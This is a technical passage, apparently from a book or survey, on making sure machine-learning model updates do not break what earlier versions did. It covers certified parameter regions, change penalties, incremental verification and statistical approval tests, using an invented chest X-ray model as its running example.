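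Comparing every version with the original detects slow changes once they add up to more than the threshold, but it can miss a reversal. Suppose version 4 differs greatly from version 1 and users have adapted to it. If version 5 then returns to nearly the original behaviour, the rule requires no notice, although users will find that the model has changed again. A second comparison, with the version currently in use, would detect this change.

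### Whether to forbid negative flips

Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model perfectly satisfies a rule that an update must not break anything, but improves nothing. In practice, the rule would also block safer models. Suppose that version 2's 60 corrections include 8 of the 10 collapsed lungs that version 1 missed, and that its 40 negative flips are 39 false alarms and one newly missed collapsed lung. Version 2 would find 97 of the 100 collapsed lungs instead of 90, but a developer following the rule would have to reject it.

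The rule would also make developers who test more thoroughly less likely to get an update approved. If an update breaks one case in 1,000, a test on 100 images has about a 90% chance of finding no flips, while a test on 10,000 images would almost certainly find some.

A strict ban on negative flips causes more problems when some labels are wrong. In the earlier example of selective labels, 4 of version 2's apparent false alarms were really collapsed lungs, so the ban would count 4 correct detections as negative flips. Hatherley raises a related difficulty with conditions such as sepsis. Doctors have no agreed definition or test for them, so nobody can say for certain which changes are regressions.

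These objections rule out a total ban, but the average alone is a poor basis for approving an update. Version 2 benefits 60 patients at the expense of 40 others, and the losses may fall on hospital A's patients while the benefits go to hospital B's. The developer can ask radiologists to examine all 40 images without telling them which version gave which answer. The radiologists could correct any wrong labels and sort the real losses by the harm they might cause. A sensible rule might then be to reject any update that misses a large collapse version 1 found, but accept a limited number of new false alarms. For errors of intermediate severity, the developer could set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that an update may cause in each group of patients.

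## Mathematical limits on what an update can change

In the methods described so far, the developer trains version 2 and then looks for damage. The developer can instead work out before training how far the parameters may move, and prove that every model within those limits keeps a stated property. The developer can then train on any data, as long as the resulting model stays within the limits.

### A model with one parameter

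An alarm takes a single measurement x and sounds when w·x is at least 1, so w is its only parameter. It must sound for every x from 2 to 3, and w·x must stay at or below 0.9 for every x from 0 to 1, which keeps the alarm silent with a margin of at least 0.1. The hardest case for the first requirement is x = 2, where w·x is smallest, so w must be at least 0.5. The hardest case for the second is x = 1, so w can be at most 0.9. Any w from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore meets both requirements. These two calculations prove this for every x in both ranges, which testing could not do because it can check only finitely many values.

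If retraining produces w = 1.2, the alarm would sound at x = 1, where it should be silent, so the developer moves w back to the nearest permitted value, 0.9. The correction is the same whether the 1.2 came from good data, false labels or an attacker, because the limits on w depend only on the requirements.

The requirements don't cover measurements between 1 and 2. With w = 0.5 the alarm sounds from x = 2, and with w = 0.9 from about x = 1.11, so a permitted update can change whether the alarm sounds for most of that range. The limits can also block a needed change. If patients at a new hospital need an alarm at x = 1, w must be at least 1, which no permitted update allows.

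### Finding a safe region for a neural network

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply the same idea to neural networks. Their specification consists of a function φ, which scores the model on a case (lower is better), and a limit δ on the average score. In their experiments, the average is the error rate on the old task. Let θ be the old parameters, D′ the new data and M(θ, D′) the change that a training algorithm makes. The algorithm is δ-safe if

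E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every possible D′,

where the cases (x, y) come from the old task. An algorithm that never changes the model satisfies this definition, as long as the old model met the specification to begin with.

To leave room for real updates, they look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region of parameter values that contains θ and in which every model meets the specification. For the alarm, it is the interval from 0.5 to 0.9. A larger region usually leaves more room to learn, so they look for the largest one they can find.

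Searching through regions of every shape is computationally intractable, so their experiments use boxes, which give each parameter its own lower and upper limit. A box leaves out some safe combinations of parameters. Suppose the alarm has a second parameter b and sounds when w·x + b is at least 1, with the same requirements as before. The box with w from 0.6 to 0.7 and b from −0.2 to 0.2 is safe. The lowest value it allows at x = 2 is 2 · 0.6 − 0.2 = 1, so the alarm sounds, and the highest at x = 1 is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so it stays silent. The combination w = 1.2 and b = −0.4 would also be safe, since the lower b makes up for the higher w. But it lies outside the box, so the developer would have to change it to w = 0.7 and b = −0.2.

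Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues check a candidate box by interval bound propagation. Each neuron passes on the lowest and highest value it could have for any parameters in the box, instead of a single number. The last layer then gives a range for the score of each answer. If the lowest score for the right answer is higher than the highest score for every wrong one, every model in the box answers that case correctly. The check takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

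The ranges always contain the true values, but they are often much too wide. If two neurons both copy the same value, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0. The method treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. These overestimates build up from layer to layer.

The search for a large box maximises

size of the box + λ · (δ − worst-case error).

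The search alternates between two steps. One adjusts the limits of the box to increase this total. The other raises λ when the worst-case error exceeds δ, which increases the penalty for exceeding it, and lowers λ when the error is below δ. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and a final check certifies the actual accuracy. The largest boxes were not the most useful, apparently because the search can easily enlarge a box by widening the limits on parameters that hardly affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stop the search early and save several boxes along the way.

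During an update, each parameter that leaves its range goes back to the nearest limit:

θᵢ ← min(max(θᵢ, Lᵢ), Uᵢ),

where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the limits for parameter i. After several updates, the parameters have to stay inside the boxes for all the earlier tasks at once, so the room can shrink each time. If the one-parameter alarm gained a requirement that w be at least 0.8, only the range from 0.8 to 0.9 would remain.

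The final check covers only the test cases it uses. To extend the result to future patients who resemble them, the developer must allow for chance. With N random cases and confidence 1 − β, the worst-case error on those cases must be no higher than

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

At 95% confidence, the deduction is about 12 percentage points for 100 cases and 4 for 1,000. Suppose the X-ray developer wants to guarantee that every update will find at least 85% of collapsed lungs at hospital A. With 100 collapsed lungs in the test, every model in the box would have to find at least 98, but version 1 finds only 90, so no such box exists. If version 1 had found 900 of 1,000, every model in the box would have to find at least 889, only 11 fewer than version 1. A less conservative formula would lower these thresholds somewhat. The developer also needs fresh X-rays for this check, because a box fitted to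 particular images will look safer on those images than on others.

### Experiments with certified regions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues divided the MNIST collection of handwritten digits into five pairs, which a small network learned one after another. In the easiest version, the network was given the pair each image came from, and it retained what it had learned under every continual learning method. In the harder versions, it had to tell odd digits from even ones or identify a digit among all those it had seen so far, and average accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive with the baselines, which included training without protection, penalizing parameter change and imitating the old model's outputs. InterContiNet, an earlier interval method, tended to shrink its intervals until they allowed almost no change. With 15,000 old examples kept to recompute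 the region, the certified method also beat A-GEM, a replay method, at identifying digits.

A box can block learning. In a separate test with only two pairs of digits, a network with an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on the second pair, less than the 25% expected from random guessing among four digits. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a few examples from the second pair to choose which parameters could move, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such examples, the best choice of parameters reached 39%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 15 to 25 points for these biased boxes. The X-ray developer should therefore collect some images from hospital B before computing a region for hospital A. The guarantee would hold without them, but the permitted changes might be of little use.

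The experiment on harder images (CIFAR-10) used a larger network, ResNet18, which was trained on the first task and then updated only in its final classifier. When the task was to tell animals from other objects, accuracy was consistently higher than the baselines', but the guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the baselines' actual accuracy.

They also took five language models that turn text into lists of numbers, and trained a single layer on top of each to detect hate speech. They certified this layer on one collection of comments and updated it on five others. The guarantees on the first collection were often substantial, but they sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data. Updating an English sentiment classifier for other languages gave similar results. The language models stayed fixed, so these experiments don't show that anyone can confine the retraining of a whole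 language model.

Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the certified method, compared with 16 seconds without protection and 70 seconds with InterContiNet, so computing time was not the main obstacle.

### Penalties on parameter change

A cheaper approach is to discourage large changes without forbidding them. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used method, adds to the training error a penalty such as

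λ · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²,

where Fᵢ estimates how important parameter i was for the old task. The one-parameter alarm shows why this guarantees nothing. Suppose the old w is 0.7, the new data add an error of (w − t)² and the penalty is 2(w − 0.7)². The lowest total is at w = (t + 1.4)/3. If the new data favour t = 1.2, the result is 0.87, which happens to be safe. If they favour t = 2, it is 1.13, and the alarm sounds when it should be silent. A stronger penalty only raises the value of t at which this happens.

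Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, compared EWC with certified regions in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In one task, the program crosses a frozen lake, laid out as a 4×4 grid, without falling into the holes. They trained it on one lake, then on a second with the holes in other places, and tested it on both (averages of ten runs):

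| Training on the second lake | Risky squares of the first lake with a safe choice | Safe trips on the first lake | Success on the second lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC penalty | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Certified region | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few wrong choices ruined many trips because each trip passed through several squares. The certificate covers every square next to a hole. If such a square has two safe moves, it is enough to prove that the program gives them a combined probability above two-thirds. At least one safe move then has a probability above one-third, and every unsafe move has a probability below one-third, so the most likely move is safe. The proof requires that the program always take the most likely move, which it does.

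A second task shows the limits of this result. A program had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After an update within the certified region, it still avoided all the poison on the old grid, but its reward there fell by about half, from 1.96 to 0.91. The specification allowed this because it covered only the poison.

Theoretical work gives further reasons not to treat penalties as safeguards. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) studies the kernel regime, a simplified setting in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. It shows that adding a penalty in this setting has the same effect as training without one at a different step size, and does not reduce forgetting.

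Other methods steer each update in a direction that should leave old answers unchanged. The condition in *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026) holds only to first order, that is, for very small steps. If the old error is (w − 0.7)², its slope at w = 0.7 is zero, so a first-order calculation predicts that no change to w will raise the error, yet moving w to 1.2 raises it by 0.25. *PLATE* (2026) gives an exact condition for zero forgetting, but using it requires access to the distribution of the old data, and approximate versions leave some forgetting in the worst case. *CRAFT* (2026) relates forgetting to how far a model's outputs shift on old prompts, but does not show that its training penalty keeps forgetting within any bound.

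Penalties are still useful in practice because they add almost no computation, work for networks of any size and often reduce the damage. But the developer has to test the updated model as thoroughly as if there had been no penalty.

### Reusing an old proof

A developer can also train freely and try to prove the property for the new network afterwards. The usual method for getting a definite answer is branch and bound. The tool first calculates rough bounds on the network's output. If they are too loose to prove or disprove the property, it splits the problem in two, often at a single neuron. The most common type of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its behaviour is therefore linear in each half, which makes the bounds tighter. The tool keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a violation. The splits form a tree, which in the worst case doubles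 in size with every additional neuron.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, observed that the trees for a network and a slightly changed version are usually similar. Their tool, IVAN, starts from the old tree and removes splits that did not help. It then calculates new bounds for the changed network, so it never assumes that the old proof still holds. In a small worked example, it needs three bound calculations instead of nine. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Ugare and colleagues note that reusing proofs is harder for networks than for programs, because updates to a network are rarely local.

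*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with Olive, a tool that first checks the branches most likely to contain a violation. In tests on 15 altered networks, one variant of Olive was on average between 1.7 and 36 times as fast as starting afresh, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 times for IVAN. But the advantage over IVAN comes mainly from networks that violate the property. When the property holds, as it should after a good update, Olive has to check every remaining branch and takes about as long as IVAN.

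The alterations were also milder than most retraining. Zhang and colleagues removed some connections or rounded the parameters, and their largest network had 6,756 neurons. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which reuses proofs differently, notes that the gain depends on the size of the change.

Some newer results concern repeated questions about one unchanged network, which is an easier problem. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times from recording combinations that earlier searches ruled out. Das, Ugare and colleagues found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) that reusing intermediate results sometimes slows verification. Their tool, which predicts when reuse will help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method.

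A proof can carry over directly if the two networks' outputs are close enough. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the fact that if no output differs by more than τ between the networks, the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival changes by at most 2τ. A proven lead of 0.5 therefore remains at least 0.1 when τ is 0.2. The paper carries proofs from a simplified network to the original, but the same bound applies in the other direction. Proving a small τ for every relevant input is difficult. *Revisiting Differential Verification* develops tools that analyse the difference between two networks directly, for networks that developers prune and retrain after validation. A version 2 that has learned to read another manufacturer's scans may differ too much from version 1 for this approach to work.

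### Repairing a network after training

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, attach a certificate to the old network for each property that a tool has proved. The certificate lists a permitted range for every neuron. They retrain with a few artificial examples of the property and a penalty for leaving these ranges, then check whether the proof still works. If it doesn't, they try to prove the property again, and if that fails, they adjust the network.

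The adjustment can be as simple as changing one number. Suppose a neuron adds a constant b to a weighted sum that lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the certificate requires a result from 1 to 2. Then b can be anything from 0.5 to 1.1, and the method picks the midpoint, 0.8. If retraining had widened the sum's range to between 0 and 1.5, b would have to be at least 1 and at most 0.5, which is impossible. In that case, the method tries to relax the certificate's ranges while preserving the property.

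Ordinary retraining preserved none of 50 properties of image classifiers, and in 5 of 42 collision-avoidance networks it broke the one property tested. It preserved all ten fairness properties of an income classifier, probably because the new data resembled the old. Pham and Sun's method preserved every property in all four groups, though accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2% in one repaired collision-avoidance network. Their theorem guarantees only that the certificates left at the end are valid, not that every property is preserved. The method can fail to restore a property, but the developer would know before release. Researchers are still extending such repairs to further properties, as in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

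### How far the guarantees reach

All these proofs need a suitable specification, which is easiest to write when the inputs have a clear meaning. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so engineers can state ranges in which the network must never output "no conflict". In the frozen lake, they can list every dangerous move. The X-ray developer has to rely on labelled images instead, perhaps with small variations. Pham and Sun define their properties for handwritten digits this way, using 25 images whose pixels may each vary by 0.01.

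If a specification is based on examples, any errors in the examples carry over to it, such as missed cases labelled "healthy". A limit on the average error also still allows negative flips, which are cases that version 1 got right and version 2 gets wrong. The developer could instead require version 2 to find every large collapse in the test set that version 1 found, and check the box against each image. This would rule out certain negative flips before training, but it would also make the box smaller.

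The guarantee also doesn't extend to patients unlike those in the test. It would no longer hold at hospital A once the hospital bought new scanners. A poisoned update could stay within the region and still contain a backdoor, because no test image carries the attacker's mark.

Network size is the biggest practical limit. Interval bounds become looser with depth, and changes in the early layers affect everything after them, so a region for a deep network may leave the early layers almost no room to change. *InTAct* (2025) tries to avoid this by limiting the signals inside a network instead of its parameters, but its guarantee applies only while those signals stay within the recorded ranges. With current methods, the X-ray developer could probably certify changes only to the last layer. That layer can only reweight features the rest of the network already extracts. If those features don't separate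 collapsed from healthy lungs on hospital B's scanners, no permitted update will help.

Anisimov and colleagues point out that their theorem does not guarantee that the region contains a useful program. Likewise, a certificate for the X-ray model at hospital A can limit what an update breaks there, but the developer still has to test whether version 2 is better at hospital B.

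## Statistical approval of one update after another

The developer wants to know how version 2 will perform on future patients but can test it only on a sample. Suppose version 1 finds 900 of 1,000 collapsed lungs in a larger test at hospital A (an invented figure, like all those for the X-ray model below). Version 2 also finds 900, but it misses 30 that version 1 found and finds 30 that version 1 missed. Another 1,000 patients would have produced slightly different numbers, so the equal scores do not prove that the versions are equally good.

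### Testing one update

A non-inferiority test is a statistical test that a new version is not worse than a reference by more than a fixed margin. The developer sets the margin ε in advance and starts from the assumption that the update is too bad to release:

(new detection rate) ≤ (old detection rate) − ε.

The update passes only if the results make this assumption implausible. To check this, the developer calculates a lower limit for the difference between the two rates and compares it with −ε. If both versions read the same n images of collapsed lungs, and the update gains g of them and loses l, the limit for a 5% error rate is roughly

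(g − l)/n − 1.645 · √(g + l)/n.

With g = l = 30 and n = 1,000, the limit is −1.3 percentage points, so version 2 passes if the margin is 2 points and fails if it is 1. The 5% error rate means that an update worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing.

The margin cannot sensibly be zero, because an equally good update would then pass only 5% of the time. A small margin is also a problem, because it requires many cases. With a margin of 1 point and the same share of changed cases, the developer needs about 3,700 collapsed lungs for an 80% chance of approving an update that is exactly as good as version 1. A hospital that sees five a week would take 14 years to collect them.

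Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, explain why it is dangerous to release an update unless a test shows that it does harm. Suppose an update lowers a score by 20 points, the developer tolerates a loss of 5, and the measurement has a standard error of 10. The rule "release unless harm is significant" approves this update 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test approves it 0.08% of the time. The first rule also gets easier to pass as the test gets noisier, so developers have an incentive to collect less data.

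The difference grows when the developer checks many groups of patients. In a simulation with 32 groups and 512 cases in each, one group's loss exceeded the tolerance by 0.2 points. The rule that looks for harm released the update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority test. When statisticians run many tests, they usually make each one stricter to avoid false alarms. For the rule that looks for harm, this correction reduces false findings of harm but also makes real harm harder to detect. The non-inferiority test needs no correction if the update must pass in every group, because a harmful update would still have to pass in the group it harms.

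However, good updates also fail more often when they must pass in more groups. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and allowed a drop of up to 3 points on any digit. With only 35 to 37 test images per digit, every proposed update failed, even in an experiment where further training had raised average accuracy. They used a cautious formula that makes few assumptions about the data. With 36 images and a 5% error rate, it subtracts about 41 points from the observed difference, so an update that scored the same as the old version would fail. About 6,700 images per digit would reduce the deduction to 3 points.

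### Small losses and false approvals

A model can get much worse over a series of updates even if each one passes its test. Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and the developer compares each new version with the one before. Version 2 may find 89% of collapsed lungs instead of 90%, version 3 may find 88%, and after ten approvals the model may find only 80%. This decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which a new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. It can happen even if the developer measures every detection rate perfectly.

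Comparing every version with version 1 limits the total loss to one point, but it can miss the loss of a later improvement, as with notices to users. If version 5 finds 95% of collapsed lungs, a version 6 that finds 89.5% would still pass. The developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with all previously approved versions.

False approvals are a separate problem, which comes from chance. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the formula. If G bad updates each pass independently with probability η, the chance that at least one passes is

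1 − (1 − η)^G.

Ten useless updates, each tested at a 5% error rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false approval. For fifty updates, the chance is 92%.

If the developer knows there will be ten updates, an error rate of 0.5% for each keeps the total at or below 5%. For a series with no planned end, the error rates can shrink so that their sum stays finite. Sun and colleagues give update number r a rate of about 6δ/(π²r²), and these rates add up to δ however many updates follow. If δ is 5%, the first update gets 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. The number of test cases needed grows moderately. For the same chance of approving a good update, the tenth test needs about two and a half times as many cases as the first, and the hundredth about four times as many.

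They tried this on AI agents that analyse data, one of which decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance. A language model proposed ten successive changes to each agent. Without a check, the agents' false positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. With the shrinking error rates, the false positive rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept most of the available improvement. But the researchers could simulate as much fresh test data as they liked, whereas the X-ray developer has to wait for data from new patients.

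### Approval policies compared in simulation

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares six policies for approving a series of updates. The two extremes are never updating and approving every update. Two others use ordinary tests at a 5% error rate, comparing each new version with either the first version or the latest approved one. The last two require each new version to pass a test against every previously approved version, and they also limit the total error.

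One of these policies limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. The other sets its limit relative to the number of proven improvements, so a developer earns a larger error budget by showing that a new version is better. In both, the developer tests a new version against the approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. A bad update can therefore be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so making more comparisons does not increase the error.

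The simulated models sorted patients into sick and healthy. Feng and colleagues measured sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity, with a margin of 5 points for each. An update had to be non-inferior on both and better on at least one. They ran each simulation 50 times. In one, every proposal was slightly worse on one measure and improved by half as much on the other, alternating between the two, for 200 steps. In another, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between decline and improvement every ten steps. In a third, every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use. The results for sensitivity were:

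| Policy | Slow decline: final version | Rise and fall: final version | Large improvements: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | no useful model left | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Test against latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit relative to improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

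Testing against the latest version led to bio-creep in the first simulation, where about nine approvals lowered sensitivity by 7 points and specificity by a similar amount. Testing against the first version failed in the second simulation, because the first version was weak and versions that had lost much of the earlier gain still beat it. The policies with error control avoided both problems.

The only drawback of the controlled policies was that patients waited longer for the better models. Feng and colleagues write that, in the simulation with large improvements, the final versions under one controlled policy and under tests against the latest version differed by 4% on average. But their table of results shows almost identical final versions for all the policies that allow updates.

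The protection also weakens over time, because an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window allows an expected two over ten successive windows. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and suggest that experts could thoroughly review the system every couple of years. The policies also assume correct labels and a stable population. When the simulated population changed so that different versions were best at different times, the policy that limits bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the unchanged first model.

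### Approval when the data change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, replaced the fixed policy with a learned one. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from accepting everything to trusting no model at all. Each strategy has a weight, which changes after every batch of labelled cases:

new weight ∝ old weight · exp(−λ · loss),

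where λ sets the speed of learning. Suppose two strategies start with equal weights, λ is 1.6 and their losses are 0.1 and 0.3. Their weights become 58% and 42%. If a strategy keeps doing badly, its weight shrinks towards zero. The model in use is a weighted mixture of versions, and it can abstain, which for the X-ray model would mean leaving an image in the queue without a score.

Because abstaining incurs a fixed loss δ, the average loss is guaranteed to stay below δ + ε if the population changes by no more than a stated amount at each step. In four simulations, two with changing data and two with stable data, the method did about as well as the best fixed strategy or better, by abstaining more when the population kept changing. On ten years of intensive care records, the loss of a locked model that predicted death rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the learned policy kept the average at about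 0.08. Approving every update had a slightly lower average loss, 0.075, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

The guarantee is loose. Feng set δ in the simulations to the loss of the first approved model and ε to 60% of δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss of up to 1.6 times that of the first model. The average can stay within this limit even if one month is very bad. The method also needs correct labels for a random sample of patients at every step, which hospital B cannot easily obtain.

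### Saving labels and time

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces the need for labels. If two versions give the same answer for an image, they are both right or both wrong, so the label cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. If ρ is the share of images on which they disagree, then

|change in accuracy| ≤ ρ.

When ρ is below the margin, the update passes without labels. Otherwise, experts label only a sample of the disagreements. In replays of hundreds of real updates, mostly to the final layer of a classifier, 56% of the harmless ones passed without labels. Audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled all sampled cases.

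This bound on accuracy can mislead when the condition is rare. If 5% of X-rays show a collapsed lung and the versions disagree on 1% of all images, accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point, but the detection rate could fall by 20 points. The developer would have to weight misses more heavily in the calculation, which makes approval without labels much less likely. The choice of images to label must also not depend on their outcome. If doctors add a case to the sample because a patient complained, the guarantee no longer holds.

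The method covers an unlimited series of updates by giving each a smaller error rate, much as Sun and colleagues do. This makes it unlikely that any update whose loss exceeds the margin will ever pass. It only partly rules out bio-creep, though Balachandran writes that it does so fully, because losses smaller than the margin can still add up, as Zhang and colleagues point out, unless the developer limits their total or keeps comparing new versions with a fixed one. Drift is also a problem. Under sudden simulated changes, the error rate rose to 15.9% against a target of 5%, and restarting the calculation on recent data reduced it only to about 6.5%.

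An ordinary test becomes unreliable if the developer watches the results come in and stops as soon as they look good. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) avoids this with a test that works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the new version is right, and shrinks by half whenever only the old one is. The update passes when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight cases. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks the results.

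ZayxShawn tested the method on small language models that repeatedly revised their own instructions. When no real improvement was available, keeping every change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 useless changes per run, while the betting test accepted almost none. But the 5% limit on false approvals applies to each proposal separately, so ten useless proposals could again produce a false approval up to 40% of the time.

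### Reusing a test set

Labelled X-rays are expensive, so a developer will want to test several updates on the same set. Suppose the developer makes small random changes to the model and keeps those that raise the test score. Some will raise it only because they suit these images. After many rounds, the model scores well on the test set but does no better on new patients than it did before.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately fits a model to reused test data. The first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer could propose 50 changes and learned only whether each had passed a test on the same 100 cases. With an ordinary test at a 10% error rate, at least one inferior model passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the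 AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Real developers rarely try to cheat, but choosing updates in the ordinary way has a similar effect. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examined updates chosen and judged on the same validation data, across five collections of prediction tasks. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on separate data. Among accepted updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Choosing each update on one part of the data, judging it on another and requiring a clear gain reduced the overall share to 1.7% or less. On 12 clinical tasks, the share fell from 20% to zero.

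The simplest repair is to test each update on fresh data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also requires the developer to freeze the candidate before collecting the sample. If the developer has several candidates, it also helps to choose one using development data and test only that one. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, testing 100 harmful candidates on the final test data and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time.

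When fresh data are unavailable, the developer can reuse the test set but have each test return only "approved" or "rejected". The second update can then depend on the test set in only two ways, the third in four, and so on. A series of 15 updates allows 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests, and dividing the error rate among all of them restores the guarantee. Feng and colleagues made this approach less conservative by passing an approved update's share of the error rate on to later updates and by accounting for the similarity between versions. With 800 test cases and 15 mostly good proposals, simple division approved two updates on average and reached a final AUC of 0.75, while their best method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80.

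Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extended this approach to systems that propose several changes at once and never stop. They let a language model revise a classifier for 200 rounds, using the same test set throughout. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other methods were not real improvements, compared with none under theirs, and final performance was about equal. But late approvals require very strong evidence. With one proposal per round and a total error rate of 5%, the tenth test after two approvals is allowed an error rate of about one in a million.

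These repairs conflict with the advice to have radiologists examine every case that an update breaks. If the developer learns which X-rays version 2 missed and trains version 3 to read them, those X-rays can no longer independently test version 3. The developer therefore needs one set of images to learn from and another, kept hidden from it, for testing.

### Rare failures

Tests with a margin of a few points are useless for failures that must almost never happen. Suppose a model has a failure rate p and runs n independent trials without failing. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%:

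(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 3%. To show that version 2 misses fewer than one large collapse in 1,000, the developer would need 3,000 large collapses without a miss. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700.

For a system that may fail at most once per million hours, the formula gives three million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one unit. A fleet of 1,000 units running day and night needs about four months, provided they all run the same version. If the manufacturer updates the model every month and each version starts from zero, no version will reach three million hours on that fleet. To reach that total within a month, the manufacturer would need more than 4,000 units, and the evidence would be complete only when the next version was due.

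The trials must also be independent and resemble future use. A thousand images from one patient provide far less evidence than one image from each of a thousand patients, and hours of driving on quiet roads provide little evidence of how a self-driving car will perform in heavy traffic.

### How much an earlier version's record can count

A manufacturer will want to count the old version's hours towards the new one. The argument for this is that most updates change little. If the versions agree on a recorded case that the old one got right, the new one is right too. The developer can run version 2 on all the stored X-rays and have experts examine only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 0.3% of three million images, about the highest typical rate among the harmless updates that Balachandran studied, the experts would examine 9,000. If version 2 is right about all of them, it also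 has no failures in three million cases.

This argument needs four premises. The record must show that the old version made no mistakes, which selective labels can make impossible. Future patients must resemble those in the record. The developer must not have trained version 2 on the same images, because the record would then no longer be an independent test, yet updating is supposed to use these data. Finally, the model's outputs must not affect later inputs. An X-ray stays the same whichever version reads it, but a car that steers differently will meet different situations, so its manufacturer cannot test a new version just by replaying old recordings.

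*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar way to reduce the number of patients recruited for clinical trials. The design reuses data from an earlier trial on patients whom both the old and new versions of a model rate as high-risk, and recruits new patients mainly from those whom only the new version rates as high-risk. In simulated breast cancer screening studies, this cut the number of new participants by 46.6%. The saving depends on how similar the models are. Two models trained to predict cancer shared 46.6% of the patients in their top 5% of risk, but one of them shared only 2.5% with a model trained to predict breast density. The design also requires that patients, treatments and outcome measures stay comparable between trials, and that doctors follow both versions equally. It estimates the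 average benefit of acting on a model's advice, so it does not settle how much a model's past record should count as evidence about rare failures.

The case against credit for the old operating hours is that entanglement allows retraining to change any output, including outputs for situations absent from the record. On this view, the old hours are evidence about a different product. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, offers a middle position. Bayesian reasoning starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. Engineers can rarely justify so many probabilities, so the conservative form uses only the few beliefs they can defend and assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with them.

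Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that the new version's failure rate is at most L per hour, and need to show that it is at most a higher value U. After t failure-free hours, their confidence in this is at least

θe^(−Lt) / (θe^(−Lt) + (1 − θ)e^(−Ut)).

In the least favourable case, the failure rate is exactly L with probability θ and otherwise just above U, where an excessive rate is hardest to detect. Suppose U is one failure per million hours and L is one per ten million. If the old version ran for 30 million hours without failing, engineers who initially had no preference among failure rates can be 95% confident that its rate is at most L. If they are also 95% sure that the update did not raise the rate, the two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%, so θ is at least 0.9. The new version then needs about 830,000 failure-free hours, instead of three million, to give 95% confidence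 that its rate is at most U.

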